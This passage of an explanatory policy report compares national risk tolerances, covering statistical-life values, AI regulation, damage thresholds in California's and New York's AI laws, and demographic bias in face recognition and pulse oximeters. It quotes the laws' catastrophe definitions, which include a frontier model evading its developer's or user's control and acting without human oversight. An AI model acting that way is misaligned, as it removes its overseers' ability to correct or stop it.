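Here β is a policy factor that is higher for risks people choose or benefit from. If β is 0.03 and there are 1,000 sites, C comes to 0.001, the Dutch guide value. With 10,000 sites, C would be ten times lower. Two countries with the same national tolerance could therefore need different limits for each site, although the match with the Dutch value does not prove that officials derived it this way.

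**Income and the value of a statistical life.** The value of a statistical life is the amount people will collectively pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay £16.50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, the value is £1.65 million, the figure Britain's HSE gave for 2008. The US Department of Transportation used $5.8 million that year, nearly twice as much at the exchange rate then. Incomes in the two countries were similar, so income cannot explain the gap. The British figure came mainly from surveys about road safety, and the American one from the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs.

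Income matters far more between rich and poor countries. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) extrapolated from American data and estimated that the value of a statistical life averages about $100,000 in low-income countries and $6 million in high-income ones. A $1 million safety system that prevents one death would pass a cost-benefit test in the richer group and fail in the poorer one. The lower figure reflects what people can afford to pay and is not a judgment that their lives are worth less.

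Under ALARP, these values affect how far below the upper limit an operator must reduce risk. HSE's guidance mentions a suggestion that operators close to the limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. That multiplier would matter more than the gap between the British and American figures.

**Legal tradition.** HSE describes its numerical limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and a British operator who meets them must still reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Dutch regulations made the individual risk limit of 1 in a million legally binding, so an official could refuse a house because of its location on a risk map. A loose limit combined with a strong duty to keep reducing risk may produce much the same safety as a strict limit, which could help explain Ale's finding.

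**Trust in institutions.** A risk estimate assumes that people will maintain the safety valves and follow the procedures. HSE accepts that a risk can be intolerable because most people doubt that people will do so, even if experts consider the precautions adequate. A plant that is tolerable in a country where the public trusts inspectors could therefore be intolerable in a country where it doesn't. The sceptical public may expect more accidents without being more averse to risk, and it may be right if inspectors are corrupt or overworked.

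Past disasters can make a country less willing to accept a risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast, in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for young people. Officials acknowledged that deaths had been rare and that licensing normally applied to much greater hazards, such as explosives and nuclear plants, but the plan had support in the public consultation. According to TU Delft, industrial accidents also led to much of the Dutch and European policy on chemical plants.

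None of these causes leads a country to apply a single risk tolerance to everything. The Dutch government proposed a basic limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an individual's risk of dying in a flood, ten times its limit for factories. The flood committee reasoned that people get some benefit from living in a prosperous delta, while a factory's neighbours may get none from the factory.

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

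Europe has been more cautious than the United States about some risks and less cautious about others. The common belief that Europeans regulate early and Americans wait for proof of harm usually rests on a few famous disputes, such as those over Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and hormone-treated beef. But when mad cow disease raised fears about infected blood, American authorities turned away donors who had spent long periods in Britain, while many European countries were slower to act or did less.

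*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared how strictly the two sides regulated 100 risks in each year from 1970 to 2004. To avoid selecting cases that favoured a particular conclusion, the researchers drew the 100 at random from a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment. On average, they found no significant difference in strictness. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change in relative strictness.

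David Vogel describes a clearer reversal in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's from the 1960s until about 1990, and that European rules then became stricter. The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Vogel concentrates on prominent political disputes, whereas a random sample gives an obscure workplace hazard the same weight as climate change. Vogel's account may be more useful for predicting which government will act on a controversial new technology, but the random sample is a better test of whether Europe is generally more cautious, and it does not support that claim. Both studies make it unsafe to predict a government's tolerance for a new risk from its continent alone.

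### How governments rank the risks of AI

For AI, the official texts differ in which harms they put first and in whether they rank risks at all. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, compared the position in four jurisdictions in early 2025:

- **European Union.** The AI Act sorts uses into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. High-risk uses include medical diagnosis, biometric identification and critical infrastructure.
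- **United States.** There was no common ranking. Agencies judged AI within their own fields, so the Food and Drug Administration classified medical devices by the danger to patients. A federal framework for managing AI risk was voluntary.
- **United Kingdom.** Existing regulators applied their own rules to each industry, such as finance or medicines.
- **China.** Central government issued rules for particular technologies. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require output to follow "Core Socialist Values" and to avoid disrupting the economic or social order.

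A Chinese official and a European one could agree on how likely a chatbot is to produce political satire and still disagree about whether the satire is harmful, so a common limit on how often chatbots produce it would not settle their disagreement.

The European categories are also not risk tolerances in the sense used for chemical plants because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the Act does not define their boundaries by the likelihood and severity of harm. This leaves room for doubt about where a system belongs. In a study of more than 100 AI systems that Al-Maamari cites, 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk, and the classification of the other 40% was unclear.

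### What surveys about AI measure

Four large international surveys have asked people about AI, and their answers might seem a more direct guide to what each country would accept. The surveys are the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll* (2021), and an Ipsos poll reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

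| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Over 28,000 adults in 25 countries, 2025 | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | More concerned: US 50%, Italy 50%, South Korea 16% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, 2024–25 | Whether people are willing to trust AI | Willing: emerging economies 57%, advanced economies 39% |
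| World Risk Poll | About 125,000 people in 121 countries, 2021 | Whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years | Worldwide: help 39%, harm 28% |
| Ipsos, in the AI Index | Over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, 2024 | Whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Agree: China 83%, US 39%, Netherlands 36% |

People in several Asian and emerging economies are much more positive about AI than people in most rich Western countries. The pattern recurs across different survey questions, so their wording is unlikely to explain it. Sampling may explain some of it, because online panels in poorer countries tend to miss people who are rural, older or offline, and those people may see AI differently.

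Public concern about AI does not consistently match how countries regulate it. Americans are as likely as Italians to be mainly concerned, but only the Italians live under the EU's AI Act. South Koreans were the least concerned in Pew's survey, though their parliament had passed a broad AI law in December 2024. Regulation may even reduce concern, if people worry less when they expect the government to keep a technology under control. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks.

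How worried people say they are does not show how much risk they would accept. A patient can be frightened of an operation and still choose it, and someone unconcerned about AI may never have considered that it could cause a blackout. None of the four questions specifies a particular harm, its likelihood, or a benefit in exchange. A survey on AI modelled on Fischhoff and Slovic's from 1978 would come closer to measuring risk tolerance. Researchers could ask people in different countries how many extra serious power cuts they would accept in return for cheaper electricity.

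## Infrastructure damage in rich and poor countries

A power cut does more harm in some countries than in others, even when the cause is the same. Raman and colleagues give this as their first example of why industry cannot set risk tolerances alone. They support it only with a footnote, where they say that climate change affects developing countries, which produce a tenth of global emissions. That point concerns who causes a harm and doesn't explain why a damaged power grid would hurt a poor country more.

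### Loss relative to income

Suppose that an AI system's error destroys $1 billion worth of power stations and lines. The loss is about 0.003% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, and 20% of a $5 billion economy. Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a tenth of one's income hurts equally at any level. If everyone loses the same share of a year's income, x, each person's loss of welfare is:

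−ln(1 − x)

This comes to 0.000033 in the large economy and 0.223 in the small one, so the average person in the small economy loses about 6,700 times as much welfare.

However, the large economy has many more people to share the loss. The table shows each person's loss multiplied by an invented but realistic population, and adds a third country that is small but rich. Only the ratios between the totals are meaningful.

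| Economy | Population | Income per person | Welfare loss per person | Total welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 340 million | $88,000 | 0.000033 | 11,300 |
| $5 billion, poor | 1 million | $5,000 | 0.223 | 223,000 |
| $5 billion, rich | 50,000 | $100,000 | 0.223 | 11,200 |

The total welfare loss is about 20 times larger in the poor country than in the United States, mainly because each dollar matters more to poorer people. In the small rich country, the total is no larger than in the United States, but each inhabitant loses a fifth of a year's income. Someone who judges harm by total welfare would worry about poor countries, while someone who thinks no community should face ruin would also worry about small ones.

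National averages also don't show how unevenly losses fall within rich countries. A billion dollars in damage could mean the destruction of 4,000 American homes worth $250,000 each, and their owners may be ruined unless an insurer or the government compensates them.

### Spare capacity, repair time and insurance

The harm from broken equipment can far exceed the equipment's price. For example, an AI system might send a wrong command that burns out a $5 million transformer. A large grid with spare capacity could reroute the power within an hour, so the transformer would be almost the whole cost. A small country whose main substation has no backup may wait a year for a replacement. If the power shortage cuts that year's output by 10% in a $5 billion economy, the country loses $500 million, a hundred times the price of the transformer.

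Borrowing helps only a little. If the small economy in the first example borrowed without interest to spread its $1 billion loss over ten years, it would lose 2% of its income each year. The total loss of welfare per person would fall only from 0.223 to 0.202. Insurance from abroad would help far more, because foreigners would bear part of the loss. If they paid 80% of it, the loss of welfare per person would fall to 0.041, before counting premiums.

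### Hurricanes Maria and Harvey

Hurricane Maria struck the Caribbean island of Dominica on 18 September 2017. The government's *Post-Disaster Needs Assessment Hurricane Maria* (2017) put the damage at $930.9 million, about 160% of the previous year's GDP. Further losses of $380.2 million brought the total to 226% of GDP.

Dominica had almost no spare capacity. Hurricane Maria damaged about 90% of the housing stock and cut off all electricity, according to *Dominica*, by GFDRR, a disaster-reduction fund that supported the assessment. The High Commission for the Commonwealth of Dominica's *National Vision for Resiliance* argues that even the 226% figure understates the harm, because no part of the island was left intact to supply the others. When it was written, 97% of the grid was still down. *Post-Disaster Needs Assessment Hurricane Maria*, a summary on PreventionWeb, reports estimates that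 production might keep falling for one to two years.

A few weeks earlier, Hurricane Harvey had flooded much of Houston. The US National Hurricane Center estimated the damage at $125 billion. That was more than 130 times the damage in Dominica, but only about 0.6% of American GDP. Repair crews and federal money could come from states that the storm had not hit.

A faulty command or a cyberattack would rarely destroy houses, and engineers can often restart a grid whose equipment is intact. The hurricanes are therefore a poor guide to how much damage AI might cause, but they show how much a country's size and reserves affect its ability to absorb damage.

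### Limits that countries already set for power and floods

Countries choose how often they are prepared to run short of electricity. Britain plans for supply to fall short of demand for an average of three hours a year, a measure called loss of load expectation. The government kept this standard in July 2026, according to *Capacity Market reset* (2026) by CMS, a law firm. Planners in much of North America aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, that is 0.3 hours a year, ten times stricter than the British standard. Some instead read the rule as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is close to the British figure.

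The economic reasoning behind such standards is to build power stations until one more would cost as much as the shortages it prevents:

Acceptable hours of shortage per year = yearly cost of one more megawatt of capacity ÷ value of a lost megawatt-hour

In a hypothetical country, a megawatt of new capacity costs $50,000 a year and customers would pay $10,000 to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the shortage the country should accept, which is five hours a year. If customers in a poorer country could pay only $1,000, the same formula would allow 50 hours. As with the value of a statistical life, the lower figure does not mean a blackout hurts them less.

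The result also depends heavily on how analysts measure what customers would pay. *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, reports that the choice of measurement method alone could change the value of lost load fivefold. In the example above, that could reduce the limit from five hours to one without any change in what people want.

Official standards may also differ from the risk that governments accept in practice. Britain's Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government, suggested that it consider realigning the three-hour standard with the risk appetite officials show when they set capacity targets.

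These standards mainly determine how much generating capacity to build, and do not limit blackouts caused by anything other than a capacity shortage. ACER's *€11 billion spent EU-wide on fragmented electricity security-of-supply support in 2024* (2025) found that outages in the EU averaged under two hours in 2024 and that none resulted from inadequate supply. A country that meets its standard could still lose power because of a software error, so it would need a separate limit for AI in its control rooms.

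The Netherlands and the United States are both rich, but they have set very different limits on flood risk. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a standard for each stretch of flood defence, mostly between a 1 in 300 and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of flooding. The US federal flood insurance programme bases its maps and levee requirements on a flood with a 1 in 100 yearly chance. A house exposed to that flood has a 26% chance of being flooded at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

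The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because the American one describes the size of a flood and the Dutch ones describe the chance that defences fail. Geography explains much of the difference. Large parts of the Netherlands lie below sea level, and one breach near the coast could flood a region that produces a large share of national income. The Dutch standards vary with what lies behind each dike, so they already reflect the consequences of a failure.

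### A fixed sum of damage in California and New York

Two American states have written a sum of money into their definitions of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, became law in September 2025. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records, a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or of "more than one billion dollars" in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

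- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). Both states lowered the number of victims from earlier drafts but kept the billion-dollar figure. An earlier version of the Californian bill set the number at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and an earlier New York State Senate text set it at 100 or more.

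Neither definition requires the victims or the property to be in the United States. But it takes much more destruction to cause a billion dollars in damage in a poor country, where property is cheap. A disaster that destroys 5,000 homes worth $200,000 each reaches that threshold, but if homes are worth $20,000 each, 50,000 families would have to lose theirs.

In the smallest economies, such as Tuvalu, Kiribati and Tonga, a disaster could destroy property worth a full year's national output and still fall short of the $1 billion threshold. Hurricane Maria caused $930.9 million of damage in Dominica, which would have been about 7% short. Adding the $380.2 million of further losses would take the total past $1 billion, but lost production is probably not "damage to, or loss of, property". For the same reason, a long blackout in a larger economy could cost billions of dollars without meeting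 the threshold, if it left most equipment and buildings intact.

Counting victims partly makes up for this, because it gives a life in Dominica the same weight as one in California. GFDRR reports 31 confirmed deaths in Dominica and 37 people missing. The confirmed deaths alone do not exceed 50, but the total would if the missing had died, and serious injuries also count. The definitions are more likely to miss a disaster that wrecks a small economy but kills few people directly.

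Replacing the billion-dollar limit with an equal share of each country's output would make the limit too low for small countries. A billion dollars is about 0.003% of the American economy, and the same share of Dominica's 2016 GDP would be about $19,000. Legislators could instead count a disaster if its damage exceeded either a billion dollars or, say, 5% of the affected country's yearly output, which would have been about $29 million for Dominica. The choice of 5% would still be a value judgment, but disasters in small countries could then qualify.

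Many infrastructure accidents fall outside both laws, however much damage they cause. A model that makes an ordinary mistake when advising a grid operator has not built a weapon, committed one of the listed offences or evaded anyone's control. California will review each year how its law defines the models and developers it covers, but the review does not include the damage threshold. Inflation will slowly lower the threshold's real value. At 3% a year, a billion dollars would buy about a quarter less after ten years, so the definition would cover somewhat smaller disasters.

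Raman and colleagues' own proposal has a similar weakness. They recommend severity scales that run, for example, from one million to many billions of dollars of property damage. On that scale, Harvey would rank far above Maria, although Maria did far more harm relative to the economy's size. They also suggest scales for particular sectors or types of harm. A scale that measured damage relative to national income would fit their argument better.

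### The European Union's test of irreversible disruption

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident without setting a fixed sum for damage. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". It also covers a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its purpose differs from that of the American definitions. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident after it happens, whereas California's definition mainly determines which future disasters developers assess.

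The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when a disruption is irreversible. Its examples include the loss of a power substation or rail junction that would take years to repair or replace, the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available, and the loss of patient or financial records that cannot be reliably restored. Because this test takes account of repair time and spare parts, the same burnt-out transformer could cause an irreversible disruption in a member state that has no replacement but only a brief one in a member state that has a spare.

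The draft's criteria for property damage are whether it makes something unusable and how much it affects people's livelihoods. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. Damage to a fisherman's only boat could therefore qualify, however little the boat cost.

But the word "irreversible" excludes some very harmful events. A two-week national blackout that left all equipment intact might not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure under this test. It would probably still count on other grounds, because people who depend on medical devices could die.

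The European test also covers fewer places than the billion-dollar one. Providers report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so the procedure would not cover a disaster in Dominica. For general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the Union market. A failure that devastated a small economy outside the Union might have no such impact.

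### Evidence of AI-related harm to infrastructure

Few official records of such incidents exist yet. California is due to publish yearly summaries of reported incidents from 2027, without naming the companies. The European duty to report starts on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Until then, much of the public evidence comes from the developers.

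Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese group had used its model Claude for nine months in attacks on Vietnam's critical infrastructure, and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, using Claude to carry out most of the operation, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic described the second campaign as espionage, and neither report described property damage close to a billion dollars. Attackers can later use access gained for spying to commit sabotage, but these cases are evidence that attackers are becoming more capable, and do not show how much damage a country would suffer.

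Infrastructure damage depends partly on how good a country's defences are. Raman and colleagues would consider cyber risk intolerable if, among other things, models changed attackers' methods faster than defences could develop. A country whose utilities have few security staff would reach that point before a country with well-funded defences, even though attackers everywhere can use the same model.

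### Could a poorer country rationally accept more risk?

A poor country may have good reasons to accept a risk that a rich one rejects. If its grid fails every week because there are too few engineers, an AI system that balances supply and demand could prevent far more blackouts than it causes. A risk limit designed for a reliable American grid would keep the country from using that system.

The logarithmic model supports this objection, up to a point. Let g be the share by which the system raises national income, x the share of income lost if it fails disastrously, and p the yearly chance of such a failure. The country gains on balance if:

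(1 − p) × ln(1 + g) + p × ln(1 + g − x) > 0

Suppose a disaster would cost a country a fifth of its income. If the system raises income by 1%, the country should accept a yearly chance of disaster of up to 4.5%. A country that already has a good grid might gain only 0.1%, and should then accept no more than about 0.45%. The first country can rationally tolerate ten times as much risk of losing the same share of its income.

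The limit falls faster than the possible loss grows, because people who have lost most of their income suffer greatly from each further dollar they lose. If a disaster would cost 80% of income instead of 20%, a fourfold increase, the first country should accept a yearly chance of only about 0.6%, which is about one-seventh of its limit for the smaller loss.

The model also treats the country as a single person. In practice, factory owners with their own generators might collect most of the gain, while patients in rural clinics bear most of the risk. The country may also be able to avoid most of the risk and keep most of the gain. If a manual backup costs 0.2% of national income and prevents nearly all disasters, the country keeps a gain of 0.8% with very little risk. Accepting the original 4.5% risk would then make little sense, even though it passed the first test.

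A poor country could therefore reasonably accept more short power cuts than a rich one in return for cheaper electricity, but still require a stricter limit on the risk of a rare failure that would destroy its only large substation.

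## Unequal performance across population groups

Raman and colleagues' second example is a system that performs worse for some groups of people than for others. They list large-scale discrimination among the risks that could become intolerable, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. An attack is usually a single event, but discrimination can build up from millions of small errors, and whether the total exceeds a limit depends partly on how someone adds them up.

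### What an average leaves out

A system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates for each group, weighted by the group's share of the population. Suppose a diagnostic system misdiagnoses 1% of people in group A and 11% of people in group B, and two countries each allow an overall error rate of up to 3%.

| B's share of the population | Calculation | Overall error | Within the 3% limit? |
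|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% | 2% | Yes |
| 40% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% | 5% | No |

The system passes in the first country and fails in the second, even though it performs equally badly for members of B in both. The smaller a minority is, the less a limit on average error protects it. If B made up 1% of the population, the system could be wrong about every member of B and still pass, with an overall error of just under 2%.

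A regulator that limits the overall error rate has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, to weight each group by its size. It could instead weight the groups equally, which would give an error rate of 6% in both countries, or limit the error rate of the worst-served group, which is 11%.

The same thing happens in real tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated software that British police use to search for a face among photographs of people they have arrested. At one setting, if searches for people not in the database were divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women, 34% returned a match. When the laboratory reweighted the results to reflect the population of England and Wales, the figure fell to 15%.

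### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to unequal performance with *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. The highest error rate among the three systems was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points.

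Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, and Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* notes that the US agency NIST urged caution in drawing conclusions from such studies. NIST's 2019 study tested how well 189 algorithms recognise identity. Its main result, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), was that rates of false matches, where software confuses two people, varied much more between groups than rates of missed matches, where it fails to recognise one person in two photographs. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

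The two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, for example, which an airport can address by improving its lighting, and a camera at the wrong height catches very tall or short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the developer trained the software on too few faces from some groups, and an airport can't retrain it.

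But it can change the threshold. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to computing specialists, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) described the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

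Grother also showed that a single worldwide threshold can produce different false match rates in different countries. With one algorithm set to a nominal rate of about one false match in 33,000 comparisons, the rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. A bank in Accra that relied on the nominal rate could see about twenty times as many false matches among young male customers as it expected. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but the bank would turn away more genuine customers. Even countries with the same attitude to risk would therefore face different levels of it.

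### The dispute over a British police threshold

British police run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a smaller database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers from the six groups. It measured how often the software found people who were in the database. It also removed the volunteers' photographs from the database and measured how often the software returned somebody else.

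| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Whether a lower threshold makes the software more equal depends on the measure of inequality. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, but the gap is only about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about 4, while the gap grows to 39 points. The largest ratios are imprecise because the software made so few false matches for white people at 0.80 that the margin of error is as large as the rate itself. The laboratory still found the difference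 statistically significant.

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect and is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the unknown person in the police photograph. If police searches followed the ethnic mix of arrests, about 10% would be for Black people, but at a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up 25% of the top candidates that the software wrongly returned.

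According to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey based on internal documents, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

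At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. Some of the lost matches would have identified the right person and others an innocent one, but the reported figures do not separate the two. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 eliminated more than nine-tenths of false matches and lost fewer than 2% of real ones. The laboratory photographs were mostly good, however, whereas police often have only a blurred image from a security camera, so the same change could lose a much larger share of real matches in an investigation.

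Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where false match rates differ most between groups. The Home Office says the bias occurs in "a limited set of circumstances" and relies on two people, a trained operator and an investigator, to check every potential match.

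Police inspectors later found weaknesses in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article about the inspectors' report, says that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied on matches too heavily and took inappropriate action. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to false matches. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over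 a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

In the British case, the police chose the threshold, not the developer that supplies them. The police benefit from extra leads, while the people in the database bear the consequences of false matches. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could not correct the decision because it did not know about the bias. The Home Office received initial findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Sarah Jones, 2026). The ICO heard about it some 20 months later and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

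Some police forces may also have used thresholds meant for other algorithms. Campaigners quoted in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* say Essex Police took its live-camera threshold of 0.6 from a test of another company's algorithm. If so, the threshold offered little assurance, because the National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

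### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through the finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings of 92–96%, which doctors would usually find reassuring, with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken within minutes of them. At the University of Michigan hospital, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 11.7% of the readings for Black patients and 3.6% of those for white patients. At 178 other hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study included only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test, so the rates may be lower among healthier people.

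The testing standard had allowed such a gap to go unnoticed. In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Accuracy was averaged over everyone tested, so good readings from eight light-skinned volunteers could offset poor readings from two dark-skinned ones.

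The FDA warned doctors about the problem in February 2021 and proposed a stricter standard in January 2025. Its draft guidance called for at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone. It also called for manufacturers to show that accuracy does not differ too much between the bands, which would limit the gap as well as the average error. The proposal came more than four years after Sjoding's study, and researchers had reported errors related to skin colour as early as the 1980s. Meanwhile, hospitals relied on oximeters throughout the Covid pandemic to decide who needed oxygen or drugs.

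### When measures of fairness conflict

Reducing the gap is clearly an improvement for the oximeter. The choice is harder for systems that predict what people have done or will do, because a regulator may be unable to equalise everything that matters. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag people it may have overpaid. It has overpaid 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Statisticians call these percentages the groups' base rates.

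| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 100 | 200 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Paid correctly but flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correctly paid people flagged | 8.9% | 20% |

The software finds 80% of overpayments in both groups, and a flag is right half the time in both. Yet a correctly paid person in B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as a correctly paid person in A. If the office could identify and remove 89 of the 160 wrong flags in B, this risk would be the same in both groups (last row). But a flag would then be right 69% of the time in B and 50% in A, so an investigator would have reason to take flags in B more seriously.

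Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this conflict follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate, v the share of flags that are right, and m the share of real cases missed, then:

share of innocent people flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

If two groups have different base rates but the same share of correct flags and the same miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. Better software reduces this conflict, but only perfect predictions or equal base rates remove it.

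The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements could be true, because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. ProPublica cared most about people who were wrongly rated as higher risk, while the developer cared most about whether judges could rely on a score.

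The base rate may itself be wrong. Courts record arrests and convictions, and a police force that patrols one neighbourhood more heavily will record more of its crimes. The software would then rate people there as riskier, and the force would have a reason to patrol the neighbourhood even more.

### Does equality cost accuracy or safety?

Forcing error rates to be equal can make a system worse overall. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) used data from the same Florida county to compare a rule that detained the defendants most likely to reoffend with one that also had to detain equal shares of the Black and white defendants who would not reoffend. They estimated that the second rule would lead to 7% more violent crime, because courts would release some high-risk defendants and detain low-risk ones instead. Many of the extra victims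 could belong to the group the rule was meant to protect.

In the diagnostic example, a developer could also equalize the error rates by making the system wrong about 11% of group A, but this would leave many people in A worse off and help nobody in B.

These are real drawbacks of requiring equal performance, but a regulator could instead set a maximum error rate for every group. If the limit were 3%, the diagnostic system would fail in both countries until its error rate for B fell from 11% to 3%, while its performance for A could stay the same. As with the hospital triage model, the regulator might still allow an exception if doctors working alone made more mistakes about B than the system did.

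For face recognition, accuracy and equality have often improved together. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms for database searches also ranked among the most accurate. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace the biased police software. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found no significant variation between groups in the new algorithm. Much of the inequality here came from using old software, so a buyer could reduce it without giving up accuracy. No comparable replacement exists for predicting crime, where the uncertainty lies largely in people's future behaviour, so the objection of Corbett-Davies and colleagues is stronger there.

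### Why a group's past treatment matters

The same errors can do more harm to a group that has more reason to expect mistreatment. Suppose a screening programme prevents 50 deaths a year in a community, and a new AI tool makes errors that cause two deaths. If the errors become known and a tenth of the community loses trust and stops attending, about five more people will die a year, which is more than the errors killed.

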